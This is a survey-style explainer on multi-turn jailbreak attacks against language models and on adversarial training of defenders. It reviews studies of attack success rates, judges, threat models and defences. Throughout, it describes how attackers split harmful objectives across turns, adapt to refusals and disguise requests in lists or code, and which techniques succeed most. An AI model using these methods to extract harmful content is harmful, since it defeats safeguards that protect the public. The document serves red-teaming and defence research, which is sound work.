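# Multi-turn adversarial training and evaluation of language model defenders

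## What are attackers, defenders and turns?

In multi-turn adversarial training, an attacker, which may be a person or another language model, holds conversations with a language model and tries to get harmful content out of it. The developers then train the model to refuse where it complied, and let the attacker try again. Multi-turn evaluation uses the same sort of attacker only to measure how often the model still complies. Most of this work began with single-message attacks, and much of the evidence still comes from them.

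A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it further to turn it into a chatbot, and part of this training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, while still helping with the many harmless ones. These two goals conflict. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) observes that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to be helpful. Refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful is called over-refusal, and complying with it is called benign compliance. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a request for a program that deletes government files with a request for one that reads public government files. A model that refuses both has learned to avoid a topic,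 which is easier than learning to recognise harm.

A jailbreak is a message or conversation that gets a safety-trained model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Ordinary text typed into the chat window is often enough. Red-teaming is the organised search for jailbreaks and other failures. The survey *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations used in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. Definitions in AI differ slightly on whether red-teaming includes fixing the failures it finds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities and outputs, and *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts this definition. Ganguli and colleagues also include the next step,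 in which developers update the model to avoid the harmful outputs the red team found, and adversarial training needs both steps.

### The parts of an attack

An invented example helps define these terms. A publisher runs a chatbot that answers questions about a forthcoming detective novel, and has trained it not to reveal the murderer. A reader who wants the name first asks who is staying at the country house, and the chatbot lists the guests. She then asks directly who the murderer is. The chatbot declines to say, but adds that only the doctor and the gardener are left in the house by the last chapter. In her third message, she uses this detail to ask for an apology note that one of them might leave for the other on the final morning. The chatbot writes a remorseful note and signs it with the doctor's name.

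The chatbot is the *defender* (many papers say "target" or "victim") and the reader is the *attacker*. The *objective* is the result the attacker wants, here the murderer's name, which stands in for harmful content. One message from the attacker and the defender's reply make up a *turn*. The whole conversation, three turns long, is one *attempt*. If the reader closes the window and starts a new conversation, she begins a second attempt, and the defender no longer has access to the first.

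The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether the attack worked. Even the toy case takes some judgment, because the note never states that the doctor is the murderer. A crude judge that searches the last reply for refusal phrases would find none and record a success, but it would also have recorded a success if the chatbot had signed the note with the wrong name.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful or, in some papers, the share of objectives that the attacker reaches. The two figures can differ when the attacker may try more than once. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an ASR in 66 of them. As judge, 39 of the 76 papers used a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe), 35 used a general language model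 with written instructions, 14 matched refusal phrases and 13 used people. Papers often combined these methods.

An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it, because judges can disagree about the same replies. Wan and colleagues gave the same replies to eight automated judges. On 520 replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, one classifier put the ASR at 1.9% and another at 7.7%, while a human reader put it at 5.0%. The first classifier's figure was low mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. The second's was high because it counted refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. The human figure comes from one reader, an author of the paper, so it is only a reference point.

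### The interaction as a formula

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper on training both sides, write an attack of up to *K* turns as two alternating steps. Let *o* be the objective, *p* a message from the attacker and *r* a reply from the defender, and let *h* be the history, which holds every *p* and *r* from the turns before the present one. Leaving out the attacker's standing instructions, turn number *k* then looks like this:

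$$p_k \sim \pi_A(\,\cdot \mid o,\; h_k)$$

$$r_k \sim \pi_D(\,\cdot \mid h_k,\; p_k)$$

The symbols π_A and π_D give the probability of each text that the attacker and the defender, respectively, might write next. The sign ~ means "is drawn from", so the same conversation can go differently on a second run. The terms to the right of the bar are the information available to the writer. The attacker's message depends on the objective and on everything both sides have written so far, and the defender's reply depends on the conversation up to and including the latest message. The objective appears only in the upper line, so the defender has to work out from the conversation what the attacker wants. Private reasoning, which a model writes before its answer and the other side does not see, would need its own terms.

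An attack in a single message is the case *K* = 1. No earlier messages or replies exist, and the two lines shrink to

$$p_1 \sim \pi_A(\,\cdot \mid o), \qquad r_1 \sim \pi_D(\,\cdot \mid p_1).$$

The attacker so far has been a *closed-loop* attacker, one that reads each reply before it writes the next message. An *open-loop* attacker writes all its messages before it sees any reply. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, express this as one draw of the whole list:

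$$(p_1, \ldots, p_K) \sim \pi_A(\,\cdot \mid o)$$

A language model writes such a list from beginning to end, so each message can still build on the ones before it. Written out message by message, the formula becomes

$$p_k \sim \pi_A(\,\cdot \mid o,\; p_1, \ldots, p_{k-1}),$$

which is the closed-loop line with every *r* struck out of the history. The defender's line stays as it was, because the defender still answers each message with the full conversation in view.

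In the novel example, an open-loop attacker could have written the first two messages. It could have written the third only by luck, because the defender introduced the doctor and the gardener in a reply. But an open-loop attacker is more efficient. Feng and colleagues point out that it has to search only through possible messages, while a closed-loop attacker faces every combination of messages and replies, and that it can produce its scripts in batches without waiting for the defender.

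The difference between the two disappears when there is only one turn, because there is no earlier reply to read. A test made of single messages cannot measure how well a defender resists somebody who reads its replies and builds on them. An attacker can still learn *between* attempts, by reading a refusal and sending a better message in a new conversation, but the defender then sees each message without the earlier ones.

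Researchers differ in which replies they judge. Feng and colleagues judge only the last reply. During training, Bullwinkel and colleagues score every reply between 0 and 1 and end the conversation as soon as a score passes 0.9, to catch a defender that gives in partway through and recovers later.

### Find failures, train on them, repeat

In its basic form, adversarial training finds inputs on which the defender fails, trains the defender on them, and then looks for new failures in the improved defender. The last step is necessary because the retrained defender may fail on different inputs, which an attacker that keeps sending the same messages will miss.

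Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in the Meta paper *MART*, trained an attacker and a defender, both language models, in repeated rounds. They wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand and kept 1,700 of them for training. In each round, the attacker received messages that had worked before and wrote similar ones. The defender answered them, and two scoring models rated every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Messages that drew unsafe answers were used to train the attacker, and answers that scored well on both counts were used to train the defender. The helpfulness score excluded safe but unhelpful answers, such as a flat refusal to write an insulting tweet, which rated 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. An answer that called tax evasion illegal and then listed lawful ways to save tax was kept, with ratings of 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

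After four rounds, the defender gave unsafe answers to adversarial prompts up to 84.7% less often, though it had started with little safety training. Every attack was a single message.

Ge and colleagues trained both models by imitation, so each learned to reproduce good examples. Much of the later work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model's current way of responding, written as π in the formulas above. The *reward* is the score that an attempt earns. The *update* adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-reward text more probable and low-reward text less probable.

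The reward often comes from another model. In the standard method that Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, describe, people mark which of two replies to a prompt is better, and a reward model learns to give the better one the higher score. The policy then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}),$$

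where *r(x,y)* is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, here a score and no longer a reply. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was at the start: KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how much the difference costs. The penalty keeps a model from abandoning ordinary language for whatever odd text happens to score well.

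Bullwinkel and colleagues use an update that compares attempts with one another. In a simplified case, an attacker makes four single-message attempts at one objective and earns rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each failure, so the update makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely. If all four attempts earn 0, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. An attacker trained too early against a strong defender can therefore stop improving.

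The attacker and defender can learn from the same score. Bullwinkel and colleagues reward the attacker for a high harm score on the defender's reply and the defender for a low one. They also mix harmless requests into the defender's training and reward it for answering them well. Without those requests, the defender could most easily get a high reward by refusing everything.

### From crowdworkers to co-training

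*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) used one language model to attack another. The attacker wrote questions, the defender answered, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Half a million questions from an attacker without special training drew offensive answers 3.7% of the time. Training the attacker with reinforcement learning raised this rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", so it was mostly repeating one trick. The defender, a chatbot built on DeepMind's model Gopher, had only a written prompt to keep it polite, so these rates are weak evidence about models with safety training. The paper also had the two models hold whole conversations and proposed training them jointly, "repeatedly finding and fixing failures". Later that year, Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 attacks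 by 324 crowdworkers, most of them one to four turns long. The crowdworkers were closed-loop attackers, because they read the defender's answers during the conversation.

In 2023, *MART* introduced automated repair in rounds. Co-training means training the attacker and defender in one process, so that each adapts to the other. It became a busy line of research from 2025, but there were earlier examples. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treated the dialogue as a game over several turns and optimised both players. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to update a separate attacker and defender alternately. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used self-play, in which a single model plays both roles, and fed the model's newest attacks straight back into its training. Each of their games consists of one message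 and one reply.

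## How does an attack over several turns differ from one in a single message?

Over several turns, an attacker can learn from the model's replies, build up context, split the objective into harmless-looking parts, and make more tries than a single message allows. These advantages usually occur together, so developers cannot tell from a high success rate alone which of them made the attacks succeed. They need to know because the remedies differ. For example, a cap on the number of messages would hinder an attacker that relies on many tries, but would do little against one that needs only a single well-planned conversation.

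### What a conversation could add

A refusal may reveal the word or purpose that caused it, so the attacker can choose another word or claim another purpose. A partial answer is even more useful. In the detective-novel example, the chatbot declined to name the murderer, but its refusal narrowed the suspects to two. But an attacker can also get feedback between separate attempts. PAIR, an automated attack from 2023, uses the defender's answer to rewrite its message, then sends the new version in a fresh conversation.

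In a conversation, unlike in a single message, the text that a language model continues includes its own earlier replies. If it has answered three questions helpfully, a fourth helpful answer fits the pattern. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) add in *MT-JailBench* that by the time the harmful request becomes explicit, the defender may have accepted part of the attacker's framing or already written some of the material. Refusal training may not prepare it for this, because developers often train on short, single-turn conversations, as Li, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. But an early refusal also stays in the history, which can hurt the attacker.

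An attacker can also split an objective so that no single message looks harmful. A filter that checks one message at a time then has little to detect, and the defender has to combine the parts to recognize the objective. The attacker could instead list all the parts in one message, so spreading them over several turns helps only if the defender or the filter gives more weight to the latest message than to the whole conversation.

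Finally, a defender's replies vary from run to run, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. An attacker that stops at the first success needs only one such answer, and it can make five requests over five turns instead of the usual one in a single message. More turns could therefore raise the success rate even if the defender had no access to earlier turns.

### The same words in one message or several

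In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) sent the same attacks in both formats. They took objectives from a public list of harmful requests, replaced the revealing words with innocent ones and supplied a key for translating them back. In their harmless example, "write an academic paper" becomes "build an interesting birdhouse". The defender received the text in one message or in pieces, with the key first and the coded instruction last.

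This design removes two of the four advantages. The researchers fixed the pieces in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to the defender's replies, and each attempt made its harmful request only once. The remaining difference is that the multi-turn version arrived in parts, with the defender's short replies in between.

Gibbs and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and labelled the results of 382 attacks by hand. On average, 21.0% of attempts succeeded in one message and 24.1% over several turns. The gap was small, but different attacks succeeded in each format. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in one message. The pattern was reversed on GPT-3.5, where a third of the successful attacks worked only in one message and none worked only over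 several turns.

Weaker models may have failed to follow the multi-turn attacks. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single-message attacks and 16.7% of the multi-turn ones, compared with 93.5% and 87.1% for Claude 3 Opus. When the researchers counted only the attacks the model understood, the success rates rose to 28.7% in one message and 36.1% over several turns. Multi-turn attacks might therefore be more dangerous than single-message ones for models capable enough to follow them.

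Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once, which weakens the mismatch between formats as evidence that the format matters. Suppose that an attack has a 50% chance of success in either format. If it is sent once in each, it will succeed in both formats 25% of the time and in only one format 50% of the time. Two-thirds of the attacks that worked at all would then have worked in only one format, even though the format made no difference. The lopsided split on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% against 8.3%, is harder to explain this way. But those percentages match 5 and 1 out of 12, and if the counts were that small, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven more than one time in five.

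The same study tested separate filters, which screen the attacker's messages before the defender answers. Splitting an attack over several messages defeated some of them. NeMo Guardrails, a filtering tool run on GPT-3.5, let through 45.5% of the split attacks when it read each message alone and 62.2% when it had access to the whole conversation. The researchers' own filter, run on GPT-4, stopped every split attack but missed 14.1% of the same attacks in a single message. This is probably because they counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any of its messages, so splitting gave the filter more chances to catch it. The researchers' filter wrongly flagged 2.1% of entirely harmless conversations, but 35.7% of harmless ones that contained toxic words.

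### Attackers that read the refusal

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) describes an attack that uses the defender's refusals as feedback for further tries. An attacker model, Grok-3-mini, rewrites a harmful request under a pretext such as fiction or research, and a judge model scores the defender's reply. If the attack has failed, the attacker infers the likely reason from the reply and writes a follow-up in the same conversation. This repeats until the attack succeeds or runs out of turns. The attacker also keeps a record of which pretexts have worked, so it learns between attempts as well as within them.

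AutoAdv achieved 35% of its objectives against Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model, in one turn and 86% within five. It succeeded less often against GPT-4o-mini, at 54%. Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain from additional turns to the attacker's adaptation and the gradual weakening of the defender's safeguards.

Repeated tries alone could produce almost the same figure. The attack stops at its first success, so a higher turn limit can only add successes. Five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, slightly more often than AutoAdv did with feedback and context. This estimate overstates the effect of repetition, because objectives differ in difficulty and a defender that has refused a hard one four times will probably refuse it again. The conversation may well have helped, but Reddy and colleagues compared the five-turn attack with only one single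 message per objective, and they would have needed to compare it with five separate ones to find out.

According to the resampling argument, much of the success of attacks over several turns may come from the number of replies they draw, so an attacker that sent as many single messages might do nearly as well. The argument does not apply to the attacks Gibbs and colleagues tested, which asked only once in either format, but the gap they found between the formats was only about three percentage points.

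In other comparisons, the multi-turn and single-message attacks come from different sources. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of conversations two to six turns long, the conversations succeeded more often than single messages with the same objectives. A separate program, ADV-LLM, generated the single messages, so part of the gap may reflect how well each set of attacks was written.

### People in place of programs

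The difference in who writes the attacks is greatest in a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI. They hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences, all applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 240 objectives from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per objective in an ordinary chat window. If the first red-teamer only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. Finally, GPT-4o checked the successes.

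Human red-teamers reached more than 70% of the objectives against defences where the reported success rates of automated single-message attacks were in single digits. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences, counting an objective as reached if any of the six reached it. The red-teamers still did better, by between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points. On the fourth defence, CYGNET, they reached 70.4% of objectives. Earlier automated attacks had reached none in tests by CYGNET's developers, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly.

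The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset contains 537 conversations in which an attack succeeded, with an average of 5.4 attacker messages each (2,912 in total). It includes attacks on a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge.

The study replaced programs with people and single messages with conversations, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. The people also had half an hour with no limit on the number of messages, and they could switch between three settings for how random the defender's replies were. Li and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say that their results are not a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks. The study does show that a low success rate for a set of automated attacks is poor evidence of safety against people. CYGNET withstood the automated attacks better than RR, another of the defences, but the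 red-teamers broke CYGNET more often.

Red-teamers used more than one turn in 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks. This may only reflect how they preferred to work, since nobody asked them to use a single message. Li and colleagues suggested two follow-up experiments, one restricting red-teamers to a single turn and the other condensing their conversations into one message.

### Conversations folded into one message

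In the second experiment, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took the attacker's side of the 537 human conversations and combined each into a single message in three ways: as a bulleted list, as a numbered list and as a list inside computer code. They then sent four models both the original messages, turn by turn, and the single-message versions. GPT-4o judged the results using the StrongREJECT scoring guide. The table gives the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

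| Defender | Original, turn by turn | Bulleted | Numbered | Code | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |

The paper's main claim, that folding raises success by up to 17.5 percentage points, rests on the last column. That column counts a conversation as a success if any of its three folded versions worked, so the single-message attacker gets three tries and the original conversation gets one. Individually, the folded versions beat the original in six of the twelve comparisons and did worse in the other six. Folding therefore makes little difference on average, though its effect varies widely between models. This is still a striking result, because the messages were written for a conversation.

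The folded attacks were somewhat weaker by a stricter measure, drawing fewer replies with the highest possible harm score in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of such replies fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. One possible reason is that a folded message asks for answers to all the questions at once, so the harmful part gets less space. Some tactics also depend on a real exchange. For example, telling the defender to carry on from its refusal worked less well in a folded message, though irrelevant distracting instructions worked better.

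We can learn little about feedback from these results. The red-teamers wrote their messages while reading a defender's replies, so the scripts already contained whatever they had learned from those replies. Ha and colleagues then replayed the scripts word for word to other models. Their experiment tests whether a finished script has to arrive over several turns, and in most cases it doesn't. It does not test whether anyone could have written the script without seeing the replies. The layouts may also have helped by disguising the requests, since a request is harder to recognize inside computer code.

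Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, passed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the folded versions, depending on the format. Spreading an attack over several turns therefore helped somewhat in getting it past this filter, though it had not helped against the GPT-4 filter of Gibbs and colleagues.

### Turns that help and turns that hurt

If a multi-turn attack can be condensed into one message, many of its turns may be unnecessary. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing one earlier turn at a time from finished conversations and having the defender answer the attacker's unchanged last message again. In successful attacks, removing a turn made the last reply safe in 47.1% of cases. In the other 52.9%, the attack still succeeded, so the removed turn was redundant.

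The 47.1% probably overestimates how many turns the attacks needed, because the defender wrote a new last reply each time and some of those replies would have been safe even with the full history. The figure is still consistent with a real effect of context, at least on the open models in the study.

Earlier turns could also hurt the attacker. In failed attacks, 5.9% of the deletions turned the failure into a success, so the deleted turn had apparently made the defender more likely to refuse. How much an early refusal matters depends on the defender. Attacks often recovered from a refusal in the first two turns against Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, but rarely against gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Against a defender like gpt-oss-20b, an attacker would do better to start a new conversation than to argue, which would mean going back to separate attempts.

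He and colleagues also compared existing single-message and multi-turn attacks on three defenders, with one attempt per objective. Averaged over all the tests, three single-message attacks achieved between 20.1% and 40.9% of objectives, and four multi-turn attacks with untrained attackers achieved between 21.7% and 38.4%. These ranges are nearly the same, as one would expect from the resampling argument.

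Results differed greatly between defenders, which the averages don't show. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best single-message attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached about 70% of objectives and beat all four multi-turn attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, no single-message attack got past 5.5%, while two of the multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, reached between 27% and 41%. The other two multi-turn attacks stayed below 11%. The methods differ in more than their format, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that how much a conversation helps an attacker depends on the defender, and that it may help most where single messages rarely work. Attackers trained for conversations scored higher than all of these attacks on each of the three models. Their lead over AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5-7B was sometimes only a point or two, but on gpt-oss-20b they reached more than 60% of objectives.

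### Which parts of an attack do the work?

Published multi-turn attacks use their own turn limits, retry rules and judges, and these choices can matter more than the attack itself. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five of them in one framework and compared them on 159 HarmBench objectives. They first ran each attack as its inventors intended, with up to 50 messages to the defender. Then they allowed at most 10 messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table shows the percentage of objectives reached against GPT-4o.

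| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 |

Crescendo, which starts from a harmless topic and moves towards the objective in small steps, had hardly used the large budget, and it rose from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes when it could no longer switch approaches. Foot-in-the-Door kept most of its successes under the small budget, but the three judges agreed on few of them, so its original score mostly reflected a lenient judge.

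All the attacks scored lower against GPT-5, the stronger defender in the study. Under the strict rules, X-Teaming did best with 25.2%, followed by Crescendo with 18.3%. Chain of Attack, which had reached 81.1% of objectives under its own rules, fell to 11.3%.

Zhang and colleagues tested which components of the Crescendo attack mattered by swapping them one at a time for their counterparts in other attacks. Replacing the part that writes the next message made the largest difference, and every alternative lowered the success rate substantially. The rule for rewriting a message after a refusal and the rule for deciding whether to continue, retry or start over each had a moderate effect.

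There is some evidence that feedback helps the attacker. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, generate each message based on the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the higher scores, but the five attacks also differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, an attacker gains more from adapting its next step to the defender's replies than from revising messages the defender has refused.

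They also found that running one good strategy many times worked about as well as trying a planned variety of strategies. X-Teaming lists different strategies and tries them one after another, while Crescendo uses one strategy with messages that vary from run to run. With the other components held the same, Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming rose more slowly to about the same rate.

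The best combination used Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rules for rewriting and retrying, and it had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 defenders. The comparison shows what makes some multi-turn attacks more effective than others, but it included no single-message attacks, so it doesn't measure how much an attack gains from using several turns.

### Giving both formats the same number of replies

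A fair comparison of multi-turn and single-message attacks would let both attackers see the same number of defender replies. If one attacker gets a five-turn conversation, the other should get five single-message attempts at the same objective. The same judge should read every reply, and one harmful reply should count as a success for either attacker. Otherwise, multi-turn attacks succeed more often partly because they have more chances, as may have happened in *AutoAdv*.

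Within that budget, changing the single-message attack can separate the four advantages. Sending an identical message five times in fresh conversations measures the effect of repetition alone. An attacker that reads each reply and rewrites its message before the next fresh conversation, as PAIR does, also has feedback, but the defender still has no history. Comparing this attacker with one that continues the same conversation would isolate the effect of shared context, provided the same model writes both attackers' messages. Comparing an open-loop script of five messages with the same script folded into one message and sent five times would isolate the effect of splitting.

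Comparing attacks at an equal number of replies puts gradual attacks at some disadvantage. Crescendo starts with harmless questions that could not produce a harmful reply, so five turns may contain only one or two real attempts, while five single messages contain five. A conversation that succeeds as often as repeated single messages has therefore made better use of its real attempts, and one that succeeds more often has a clear advantage. Reporting results at several numbers of replies would be useful, because repeated single messages may succeed more often at five replies and conversations at fifty, or the reverse.

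A real attacker can hold long conversations, start new ones and send single messages, so a developer who wants to know whether a defender is safe should test all of these. Comparing conversations with single messages at equal numbers of replies helps the developer choose a remedy. Li and colleagues mention rate limits, which restrict how many messages a user may send in a given time, as a possible defence. If conversations lose their advantage in the equal comparison, rate limits and better training on single messages would deal with much of the problem. If they keep it, as the results on gpt-oss-20b suggest they might, the developer has to train the defender on whole conversations.

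## What do the attacker and the defender each know?

An attacker who knows more about the defender may have a much better chance of success than one who receives the same number of replies but knows less. Someone with a copy of the defender's hidden instructions can plan around them, while an ordinary user has to discover them by trial and error. The outcome also depends on whether the defender can see the whole conversation or only the latest message. Researchers specify these conditions in a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, can do and can see.

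### How much the attacker can see

The table lists seven levels of access, from most to least. *Weights* are a model's internal numbers, and *gradients* show how a small change to a message or a weight would change the output.

| What the attacker has | What it can do with it | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Calculate which wording makes a harmful reply likelier, or retrain the model to stop refusing | Anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one |
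| Output probabilities | Measure how close a refused request came to an answer | Customers of a programming interface that returns them |
| Hidden instructions | Look for cases the instructions leave out | Someone with a leaked copy |
| A description of the defence | Design an attack around it | Readers of the paper that introduced the defence |
| The filter's verdict | Reword a message until the filter passes it | Users of a service that shows a notice when its filter blocks something |
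| The text of replies only | Learn from refusals and build on partial answers | An ordinary user of a chatbot |
| Nothing | Send messages prepared in advance | Someone who plants a jailbreak in a web page for a chatbot to read |

An attacker who has the defender's weights has little need for a multi-turn conversation. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that uses gradients to search for text that makes the defender likely to begin its reply by complying. The attacker could also retrain its own copy of the defender until the copy stops refusing, and no filter or rate limit would interfere.

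Access to the defender's output probabilities lets an attacker measure progress that isn't visible in the text. Suppose two wordings of a request both draw a refusal, but the chance of an answer was 0.1% for one and 5% for the other. An attacker that sees only the text has no basis for choosing between them, while one with the probabilities can develop the more promising wording. Access to the filter's verdict helps in a similar way, because an attacker that can distinguish a blocked message from an ordinary refusal can tell whether to work on the filter or on the defender.

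A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. For example, someone who downloads an open model has its weights but not the instructions a company adds when it builds a product on that model. An attacker with any kind of access may also have a description of the defence. Most studies of multi-turn attacks give the attacker only the text of the model's replies, though a determined attacker may have more.

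### A game with partial information

Game theorists describe such situations as games with partial information. The full situation is a hidden state, and each player observes only part of it. In the notation used earlier, *o* is the objective and *h* the history of messages and replies. Let *z* stand for the defender's hidden instructions, *a* for the attacker's private reasoning and *d* for the defender's. The state at turn *k* is then

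$$s_k = (o,\; z,\; h_k,\; a_k,\; d_k).$$

The attacker observes *o*, *h* and *a*. The defender observes *z*, *h* and *d*, along with the message it has to answer. Only the history is public content, which both sides can see. Each side can act only on what it observes, so the two lines from the first section become

$$p_k \sim \pi_A(\,\cdot \mid o,\; h_k,\; a_k)$$

$$r_k \sim \pi_D(\,\cdot \mid z,\; h_k,\; p_k,\; d_k).$$

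More access gives the attacker more terms in the upper line. A leaked copy of the instructions adds *z*, and a visible filter verdict adds another term. An attacker with the weights has π_D itself, so it can test a message on its own copy of the defender before sending it.

For a harmless user, *o* is a harmless purpose. To avoid over-refusal, the defender has to estimate how likely the user is to be malicious.

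### Four slightly suspicious messages

Suppose that 1% of users are malicious. One user sends four messages, each of which is three times as likely to come from a malicious user as from a harmless one. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by three for each message:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{harmless})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 3^4 = \frac{81}{99}$$

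The defender's estimate rises from 1% to 2.9% after the first message, then to 8.3%, 21.4% and 45% (odds of 81 to 99) after the next three. If the defender judges each message alone, it starts again from 1% every time and never gets above 2.9%.

To act on a single message, the defender would need a very low threshold for refusing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are malicious, and each of four messages is sent, independently of the others, by 60% of malicious users and 20% of harmless ones. Refusing everyone who sends the first message would stop 60 malicious users and 1,980 harmless ones. Refusing only those who send all four would stop about 13 malicious users and 16 harmless ones. This ratio is far better, but more than half of the people refused are still harmless, so the defender might do better to ask about the purpose or leave out detail than to refuse.

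The 45% figure is correct only if the messages are independent, which they rarely are. A crime writer who asks one question about poisons will probably ask several, so the second question is weaker evidence than the first. An attacker can also choose messages that look less suspicious. If each were only 1.5 times as likely to come from a malicious user, all four would raise the probability to just 4.9%. This is one reason it helps an attacker to know how the defence works.

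### What recent threat models assume

The defender can combine evidence from several messages only if the threat model lets it see the earlier ones. Three recent papers make different assumptions about this. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents STREAM, a defence that screens conversations. Li, He and colleagues built an attack called Mastermind, and *Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026) describes another attack.

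| Assumption | STREAM | Mastermind | Transient Turn Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees the text of replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker sees weights | Unspecified | No | No |
| Attacker sees hidden instructions | Unspecified | No | No |
| Attacker knows the defence | No | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Attacker's tries | Unspecified | Limited turns, but may go back and replace a message | Unlimited messages, but an unsafe verdict from the filter ends the session |
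| Defender sees | The conversation | Its instructions and the conversation | The latest message only |

All three attackers read only text, but their positions are quite different. In Transient Turn Injection, the defender in the example above would stay at 2.9% no matter how many messages arrived. The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker remembers, which is only the previous reply in the introduction but everything so far in the formal threat model.

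The attacker in Mastermind cannot forge the defender's earlier replies, but it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message. It keeps a record of the abandoned branch that the defender cannot see, so a refusal there does not make the defender more likely to refuse later messages. This could matter a great deal against a defender like gpt-oss-20b, which rarely complied after an early refusal in the tests by He and colleagues.

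Kuo and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the defence works, so an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it might do better than those they tested.

### A defender that lies

The defender may also need to work out how much the attacker already knows. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a defender that protects a secret by lying about it. An attacker that is refused knows to change tactics or start again, whereas one that believes a false answer will stop asking. But a lie can fail if it contradicts something the attacker already knows.

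In one scenario, a company has three divisions, each with three departments of three teams. Diana works on the Escalation team in the Support department of the Operations division. Both sides know the company's structure. The attacker may also know Diana's division, her division and department, or nothing about her position. The defender knows her full position but isn't told how much of it the attacker knows.

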